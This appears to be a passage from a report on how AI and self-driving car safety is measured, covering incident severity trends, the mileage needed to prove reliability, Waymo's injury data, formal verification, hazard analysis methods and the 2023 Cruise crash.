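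*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how to insure AI systems, concludes that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses are rising. Its evidence for larger losses is a comparison of two cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot made up a refund policy, and in 2025, Google was sued over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The largest losses may well be rising, since companies now trust AI with more valuable work. But two cases are too few to establish a trend, and a comparison that began with the flash crash of 2010 would suggest that losses are falling.

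Severe events are also too rare for a reliable comparison between periods. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed MIT's severity ratings for 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5, the highest rating. If two periods were equally dangerous, ten such events would still split seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time. The ratings can't be meaningfully averaged either, because they show that a 5 is worse than a 4 but not by how much.

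### What the severity ratings show

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* is the broadest attempt to measure severity. It uses a language model to score each incident from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") on several kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy.

In earlier versions of the tracker, the number of incidents with moderate or high scores for several kinds of harm rose every year from 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The AI Index's total rose by 56% over the same period, so serious incidents seem to have grown somewhat faster than the rest. Over seven years, the model also rated fewer and fewer cases of toxic and malicious content as negligible. High-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk increased sharply in 2024, according to the same repository. The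 popularity of the products explains part of that increase, since any fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users exposes more than a million people.

MIT has checked the model's ratings against those of human experts, but Booth wrote in January 2026 that the method had not yet been fully validated. Most incidents are minor, so the model could agree with the experts on nearly all of them and still misrate the few severe ones, which matter most here. In the sample of ratings that Giudici and colleagues printed, the 737 MAX crashes get a 4 rather than a 5 for direct physical harm, which seems too low for crashes that killed 346 people.

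People also find the task difficult. In an earlier project by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two annotators independently classified each incident. AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe. The severity of another 16, about one in six of the total, was unclear or unknown.

Abraham and colleagues weighted their 75 self-driving incidents by severity, giving a negligible incident 1 point, a minor one 3, a substantial one 10 and a severe one 50. Seventy-two incidents were negligible or minor, three were substantial and none was severe. The weighted score rose over time, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.078). The researchers suggest that incidents may be getting more severe even though their number is stable.

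These scores are weak evidence for an upward trend. The ratings came from a field meant for impact on national security, and two well-known deaths were not rated severe, those of a Tesla driver using Autopilot in 2016 and a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The three "substantial" incidents include a navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires and a complaint that Tesla had misrepresented its software. If the two deaths had been rated severe, they would have added nearly 100 points to a total of 180. Both happened in the first half of the period, so the trend would probably have been downward instead.

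### How the forecast has fared

Recorded incidents have become more frequent, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted. The true number of failures has very probably risen too, because use has grown so fast. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly users of chatbots in the United States rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Chatbots would have had to become seven times more reliable in those two years to keep the number of failures constant.

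There is no comparable evidence that failures per use are rising. For self-driving cars, the evidence, on balance, suggests that they are falling, and Waymo's injury rates per mile are a better guide than any count of news stories. The increase has not been steady either. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents rose sharply around the time of the fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018 and returned to their usual level within a year.

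The prediction that failures will become more severe remains unsettled. Some of MIT's ratings show an increase, but they are unreliable for the worst events, and the severity of the worst case on record would have increased even if AI had not changed.

The forecast link between capability and harm has held better for deliberate misuse than for systems' own failures. As systems become more capable, the share of incidents caused by their incompetence seems to be shrinking, while the share that people cause on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Better image and voice generators make better forgeries, so improvement can add to deliberate harm. It is uncertain whether deception has also become more common per use. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers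 share code. Relative to that measure, the rate of incidents jumped in 2022 but was back near its average by 2025, even though the number of incidents had reached a record of about 13 a month. The researchers could not tell whether the danger had subsided or the programs had just become more popular.

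## What testing and proof can and cannot show

Waymo can publish injury rates per mile because its cars have already driven hundreds of millions of miles. Engineers deciding whether to release a new system have no such record. Testing can establish that the system is moderately reliable, but not that it has the extreme reliability people expect of airliners. For some programs, engineers can also prove mathematically that the code meets its requirements, but the proof covers only the requirements someone has written down.

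### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose a car has a small probability p of failing in any one mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of p need a run so long that a car with that rate would probably have failed along the way. If they want confidence C, such a car must have a chance of no more than 1 − C of getting through. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

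n = ln(1/(1 − C)) / p

For 95% confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate per mile that testers want to rule out. Ruling out a rate of one failure per million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. A 95% confidence level means that a car averaging exactly one failure per million miles would pass the test by luck one time in twenty, not that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safe.

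*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles if there were one death, and about 578 million if there were two.

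Kalra and Paddock also estimate that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%. Random variation in a count of x events is about √x, so the relative margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x, which falls to 20% when x reaches 96. A fleet with the human death rate would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people died. Driving 275 million miles without a death sets an upper limit on the death rate but doesn't show whether the true rate is just under that limit or close to zero.

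| What the fleet must show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| It is better than human drivers, if it is in fact 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing the test after 11 billion miles, but only a 50% chance after 5 billion. Detecting a 5% advantage would take 215 billion miles. Detecting a difference in injuries takes far fewer miles than detecting one in deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common.

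### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), took as their target a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. The two NASA researchers calculated how long engineers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

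| Copies on test at once | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still be very little evidence of the failure rate, so a proper test would take longer. Butler and Finelli add that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

Engineers normally fix bugs as they find them, so they could measure how fast a program improves and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each correction made failures about four times rarer. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input,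 which this trend would reach after engineers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Bugs that cause frequent errors appear early, so the ones that remain are mostly rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults takes a very long time and improves the program very little.

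Correcting a fault in software can introduce a new one, which may be worse. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore recommends treating a corrected program as a new one, so that only failure-free running since the last correction counts as evidence of its reliability.

Systems that act only occasionally are easier to test. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency may have to act only a few times in its life, and engineers can simulate those emergencies. By the formula above, they need about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure to be 99% confident that the software fails in no more than one emergency in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

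Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, an article looking back on their earlier work, accept this as progress but point out that after a billion simulated runs, the main uncertainty becomes whether the simulator matches reality and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a wrong one.

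### How much a test adds to earlier beliefs

Nobody puts an aircraft or a self-driving car through its final tests knowing nothing about it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore used Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. In the simplest case of their model, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of surviving another t hours:

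(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Here b expresses the prior belief as an equivalent number of failure-free hours. For an observer who starts out ignorant, b = 0, and the chance that the system runs another t₀ hours without failing is exactly one half. So if it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000.

If b is the observer's prior belief expressed in hours, and the system has run for t₀ hours of testing without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another b + t₀ hours. Suppose a regulator wants this figure to be a million hours and the maker can test for only 1,000. The observer must then start with b = 999,000, so the test contributes only a thousandth of the final confidence and the prior belief supplies the rest.

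Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such strong beliefs. A good development method is one possible source of such confidence. But if a method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success in the next is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new system misses its target.

These limits apply to what engineers can show before release. The system they build may well be better than they can prove. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent airliners matched the claims engineers had made for them, but also that engineers who were no less competent built the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight ended in disaster.

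Strigini and several colleagues later applied this approach to cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Their method requires only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and assumes the worst about the other 10%. If the test produces no fatal crashes, the worst case is a car only just deadlier than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to pass.

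An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so testing must roughly double the odds. Each mile without a death slightly raises the odds that the car is the safer one, and 69 million such miles are enough. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which testing must multiply by 171, and that takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

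The saving depends entirely on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, might justify it. That seems optimistic, since Waymo's cars have about a sixth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, which is very good but far from a hundredth. One death would also undermine such a belief. A company with the same starting point would then need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times as many as under standard Bayesian assumptions.

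### Whether a large fleet solves the problem

In December 2025 Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, criticized the RAND calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), on a mailing list for safety engineers. He accepted that 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, but he called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving one hour a day for 250 days a year at 25 miles per hour, would cover the distance in 14 years. He pointed out that Tesla alone had been selling more than a million cars a year.

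Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones was answering a different question from the one Kalra and Paddock asked, which was how a company could show that a car was safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers. By the time 100,000 of these cars are driving, someone has already decided to allow them. Strigini compared this with aviation, where the FAA can see that most types of large airliner have had few accidents. When the agency considers a new type for certification, it still has to judge whether that type will be as safe, or will be one of the rare types in which many passengers die before engineers correct the design.

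Both are right about their own question. Jones's fleet could be used to measure its death rate within a practical time, but this would mean counting deaths, about 96 of them if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers. If the cars are more dangerous, more people will die before anyone can be sure. Human drivers would also have killed about 96 people over those miles, so people would die during a delay too. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favoured early adoption for this reason, and notes the ethical problem that early adoption puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones.

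Critics also object that the calculation assumes the car, the roads and the traffic patterns never change. Strigini concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because it shows the most a company could claim in the best possible conditions, and companies often claim more.

A compromise is to release cars in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme in which a small fleet drives first, and each safe period supports a conservative prediction for the next, slightly larger exposure. The public still bears some risk, but only a few cars are on the road when confidence in their safety is lowest.

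### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Waymo has in effect run the large test that Jones had in mind, at least for injuries. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is roughly 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance can't explain a gap of that size, so any serious doubt is about whether the comparison is fair.

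Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It counts every injury crash that involves one of its cars, regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the car.

The benchmark also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that American drivers are thought not to report to the police. This correction favours Waymo and may be wrong for particular cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be about 74%. The difference would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times too high.

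The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones, and many of them drive old cars. Waymo defends this as a comparison with driving as it is, and it has no mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. The age of the cars seems to matter little. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims across 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

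Waymo's methods have been through peer review. Its researchers published comparisons in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* after 7.1 million miles and again after 56.7 million. In the later paper, as Waymo summarised it, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. With nearly five times the mileage, the figures are now 93% and 96%. The weakest result is a 48% reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, almost half of all their injury crashes.

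The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result in its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police, though the researchers had to judge from each description which crashes qualified. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The data were not independent, because IIHS relied on crash reports filed by the companies and on Waymo's own mileage figures.

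IIHS was much more critical of the federal reporting system. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and about a quarter of the reported crashes did not belong in the comparison. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for Zoox or Cruise in this way. Waymo's good results are not evidence about the other two companies.

On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The comparison hardly covers freeways or snow, so the finding doesn't extend to those conditions.

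### Deaths, and what an update does to the evidence

Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the American rate of 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but the test only works if nobody dies, and Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category.

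Waymo publishes the number of crashes that caused a serious injury or death. There were three, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers, so at most three of the crashes it has classified this way could have been fatal. This is encouraging because most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, but the two may not fall by the same proportion. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how well the simulation represents the way people would have reacted.

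Any conclusion is uncertain because the numbers are so small. If Waymo's death rate really were 82% below the national human rate, like its injury rate, it would still have had about a 40% chance of at least one death in 271.3 million miles, and so of failing the death-free test. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo probably has a lower death rate than human drivers too, but it hasn't driven enough miles to establish that or to measure the difference.

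All these figures combine miles driven with many software versions, and none of those miles were driven with the next version. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car might need after an update. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million death-free miles that they required, and its maker then changes the software. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles still count. With 99% certainty, the new version needs another 19 million death-free miles. With 80% certainty, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did, because the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in the old version but has only a weaker belief about the new one.

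Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week and would normally have about three injury crashes every 4 million miles. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about fifteen over the same distance, and the company would notice within weeks. A similar change in the death rate could go unnoticed for years, as could a fault that appears only in an unusual situation. Waymo has had to recall its software for specific faults while its average injury rate stayed low.

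Waymo responds that it evaluates every version before release and that the crash data show this process works. The data are reasonable evidence about the company's process, but they don't measure the safety of the latest version.

More detailed records would also help. A safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish the two. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

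### What a formal proof covers

A test covers only the cases that someone ran, while a formal proof can cover every possible case. Engineers write the requirement in mathematical logic, describe the program in the same logic and prove that the program always meets the requirement. Because of a counter, the Therac-25's software skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass, and a tester would have had to press the button at exactly that moment to find the error. An attempt to prove that the beam can fire only with the turntable in position would have failed at that pass, because the proof has to hold for every value of the counter.

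The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that decides which other programs may use the memory and the processor. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof about its code, about 8,700 lines in the programming language C. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in response to each request, then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. A proof checker, a program that accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic, verified the whole argument. The proof rules out kernel crashes and whole classes of common memory errors. Later work proved that the kernel can keep programs from interfering with one another, and extended the proof from the C code to the machine code for some processors.

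The proof of the seL4 kernel assumes that the processor behaves as the team's model of it does, and that the short sections of code the proof leaves out, such as the code that starts the machine, are correct. The proof also does not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, so a car could use seL4 and still drive into a wall because of an error in its steering program.

Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. First, proofs can contain mistakes, whether a person or a program produced them. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem, and proof checkers have. Second, a proof concerns a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real world. Better techniques don't remove that difficulty. If the requirement is wrong, or leaves out a situation that nobody thought of, a flawless proof shows only that the program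 meets the faulty requirement. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Proof and testing can strengthen each other. Littlewood considers a complex main system with a simple backup, such as Sizewell B's 100,000 lines of protection software and the much simpler hard-wired system behind them. Suppose tests show that the main system fails once in 10,000 emergencies, and a proof leaves a 1% chance that the backup has any flaw at all. If a flaw in the backup is no likelier in the cases where the main system fails, the chance that both fail is at most

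10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

No affordable test could directly establish a failure probability of one in a million, but it can be calculated for a complex program with a backup simple enough to prove correct. This calculation relies on a weaker assumption than that two complex programs fail independently, which experiments have contradicted. Such a backup is hard to build for a car, because braking for pedestrians requires recognising them, and software that can do this is complex.

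AI is reducing the labour needed for formal proof. The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines, more than twenty for each line of code, and that labour has limited formal verification to small and unusually important programs. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Engineers could therefore verify much larger programs and prove them correct again after every update, whereas road-test miles have to be collected again from zero.

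Someone still has to decide what to prove. An AI can draft the requirement, but a person who knows what the system is for must check that it matches what they intend. A proof can succeed because the requirement is too weak to matter, or because the proof's assumptions contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. For a self-driving car, the most important requirement is also the hardest to write. A driver understands "do not hit pedestrians", but nobody has a formula that identifies exactly which camera images contain a pedestrian.

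## Why hazards are missed in advance

Tests and proofs cannot protect people from a hazard that nobody put into the requirements. Engineers get safety requirements from hazard analysis, in which they try to list in advance the ways a system could hurt someone. They find many hazards this way, but often learn which ones they missed only when an accident happens.

### How engineers look for hazards

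In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, write down each way a component can fail, and trace the effects up to the whole system. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and rank failures by the product of the three scores. This can rank a minor fault above a catastrophic one. On scales of 1 to 5, a catastrophic failure that is very unlikely and easy to detect gets 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while a minor fault that is fairly common and fairly hard to detect gets 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

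Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is thorough but laborious. Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, told US nuclear regulators that an FMEA might run to 1,000 pages, much of it about failures with no bearing on safety. He also gave the example of an engineer who knows every way a check valve can fail but still can't predict the effect on the plant without knowing what the valve does there (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013).

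Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Analysts put the accident at the top of a diagram and trace its possible causes downward, joining them with AND and OR, until they reach events that need no further explanation. Then they look for the smallest sets of events sufficient to cause the accident. Suppose a train's doors open between stations if the controller sends a false signal, or if the lock is broken and the door motor starts by itself. One set contains only the false signal, so an analyst can see that a single error is enough to open the doors.

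A fault tree can reveal combinations of faults that are otherwise hard to spot. In *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, Turner, Wheeler and colleagues describe a tree for a plant's circulating water system that showed eight pairs of digital faults, each pair able to disable the system without any human error or broken hardware. But a cause gets into the tree only if an analyst thinks of it and decides to include it. AECL, for example, left software errors out of its fault tree for the Therac-25.

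Chemical plants mostly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the design with a set of guide words and asks about each possible deviation, such as "no flow" in a pipe.

Since 2004, Leveson has developed a different method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a loss of control. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then diagram who or what controls each process, the commands it gives, and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

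Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in the *STPA Primer*, use the example of a train's "open doors" command:

| Situation | If the controller opens the doors | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at a platform, no emergency | Safe | Dangerous if the doors are closing on someone |
| Stopped away from a platform, no emergency | Dangerous | Safe |
| Stopped, emergency | Safe, unless it acts too late | Dangerous |
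| Moving, emergency | Dangerous | Dangerous, because passengers are trapped |

All of these dangers can arise without anything breaking. In the last row, both choices are dangerous. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* shows that a program can detect such conflicts. The designers then have to resolve them, for example by letting passengers move to another carriage while the train brakes. But the table covers only the conditions that the analysts chose to include, so if none of them thinks of a person lying under the train, the table won't have a row for it.

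### What happened when researchers compared the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA produced 44% of the software safety requirements the students wrote, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took the longest, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, so it produced only about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The three shares add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers did not merge requirements found by more than one method. The shares therefore measure how much each method produced, not what proportion of the real dangers it caught.

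In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system and concluded that they gave similar results. Of the 30 hazards in their list matching the two analyses, STPA alone found 11, FMEA alone found 8 and both found 11. (A diagram in the paper gives 9, 8 and 13, but its percentages fit the list.) STPA described the causes in more detail, but FMEA found as many software hazards as STPA.

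The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed, using the same reasoning ecologists use to count fish in a lake. FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, the total would be about twice the 19 it found, or 38. The two methods found 30 between them, so about eight were missed by both. The true number is probably higher, because hazards that are easy to find with one method tend to be easy to find with the other.

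A better test of a hazard analysis method is whether analysts using it can find the scenario of a past accident they don't know about. EPRI ran such a trial on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency. Experts in each method analysed the design, and according to the *STPA Primer*, only those using STPA found the scenario of an accident that had happened at a plant of that design.

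Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes an experienced HAZOP team that examined a fertiliser plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to shut off a supply of seal gas when one of the reactors tripped, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. Researchers later gave the same design information to an STPA team that knew nothing of the fire. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, and the researchers thought the main difference lay in what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered.

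A team spent a year on an FMEA of a blood gas analyser and found 75 dangerous scenarios, but not the one that led to the device's recall. One person using STPA found 175 in two weeks, including nine that led to the dangerous behaviour behind the recall. However, this second analysis came after the recall, and Leveson describes the EPRI trial as blind but not this one, so the analyst may have known what to look for.

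Leveson invented STPA, and most of the favourable evidence comes from her or her colleagues. The *STPA Handbook* says that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, but in Sulaman's study FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed. EPRI concluded that no single method was enough for digital systems, and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories later combined STPA with fault trees. STPA probably finds more of the hazards that involve software and commands than older methods do, but nobody has shown that it finds nearly all of them.

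### Situations that nobody has listed

A driverless car can hurt someone while every part of it works as designed, simply because its sensors or software can't cope with a situation. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with this danger. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
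| Harmless | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight | An odd situation that the car would happen to handle well |
| Hazardous | Low sun that blinds a camera | A situation that nobody has thought of and the car would handle badly |

The standard calls for engineers to shrink both hazardous groups. They can deal with a known hazard by changing the design or keeping the car off certain roads. They have to search for unknown hazards with test drives and simulations until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

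The *STPA Handbook* gives a harmless example of an unknown situation. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked perfectly, but when customers took the cars on ferries, it disabled them because they were moving with their engines off. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

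Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that companies can't make self-driving cars safe just by fixing such surprises one at a time. In an invented example, two fleets each meet a surprise every 10,000 miles on average. The first fleet faces only ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100,000 miles. After 10 million miles, it has met each kind about a hundred times, and its engineers can fix them all. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. After the same distance, it has also met about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are different, so fixing every one removes only about 1% of the danger.

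A company can estimate which fleet its own resembles from its log of surprises. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose that a particular kind of surprise has probability p of being the next one. The chance that it appears exactly once in a log of N surprises is

N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

The chance that it appears for the first time as the very last entry is

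p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

The first expression is N times the second. Adding up over all kinds, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is N times the chance that the last surprise was new. Therefore:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all surprises logged

If a company has logged 1,000 surprises and 200 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 200/1,000, or 20%. Suppose its cars meet a surprise every 1,000 miles. Even if the engineers fix every kind in the log, the cars will meet a new one about every 5,000 miles.

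This Good–Turing estimate doesn't show how dangerous the new surprises will be. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a company that moves into a snowy city can't rely on its log from Phoenix. Finally, the estimate depends on how finely people sort the surprises. A log that separates children on scooters from adults on scooters will have more kinds with only one entry, which raises the estimate.

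Koopman's argument is strongest against fixing situations one at a time, and engineers can do better by designing general responses. A car that slows down for any object it can't identify doesn't need separate training for sofas and escaped horses. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that such responses, along with good driving in ordinary traffic, can prevent many injuries even though new situations keep arising. But a general response must be safe in every situation where the car uses it.

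### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

After some collisions, Cruise's robotaxis would pull over to the side of the road. This is usually sensible, since a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In San Francisco, it made a pedestrian's injuries worse. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise, which published their findings in January 2024. They describe these steps:

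1. At about 9:30 in the evening, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. Both moved off when it turned green.
2. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's.
3. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Its driver left the scene.
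4. The Cruise car began to brake but hit her at nearly 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.
5. Its software misread the collision as an impact to the side of the car, and so chose to pull over.
6. The car drove about 20 feet, reaching almost 8 miles per hour, with the woman trapped underneath.

She survived with severe injuries. Exponent found that her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never recognised or tracked them as part of a person. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

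In STPA terms, "pull over" was an unsafe command when a person was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. At that rate, Cruise should have expected 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions by then, so its road data might well have contained no earlier example.

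Regulators did not get a clear account of the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, about a hundred Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA and California's DMV by video call that day. They planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, but had connection problems in some meetings and did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV says that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

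Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, and blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. But Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. An incomplete report also keeps other companies from learning about a new hazard. Engineers who read only that a car hit a pedestrian and stopped have no reason to check what their own cars would do next.

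### How accidents come to look predictable

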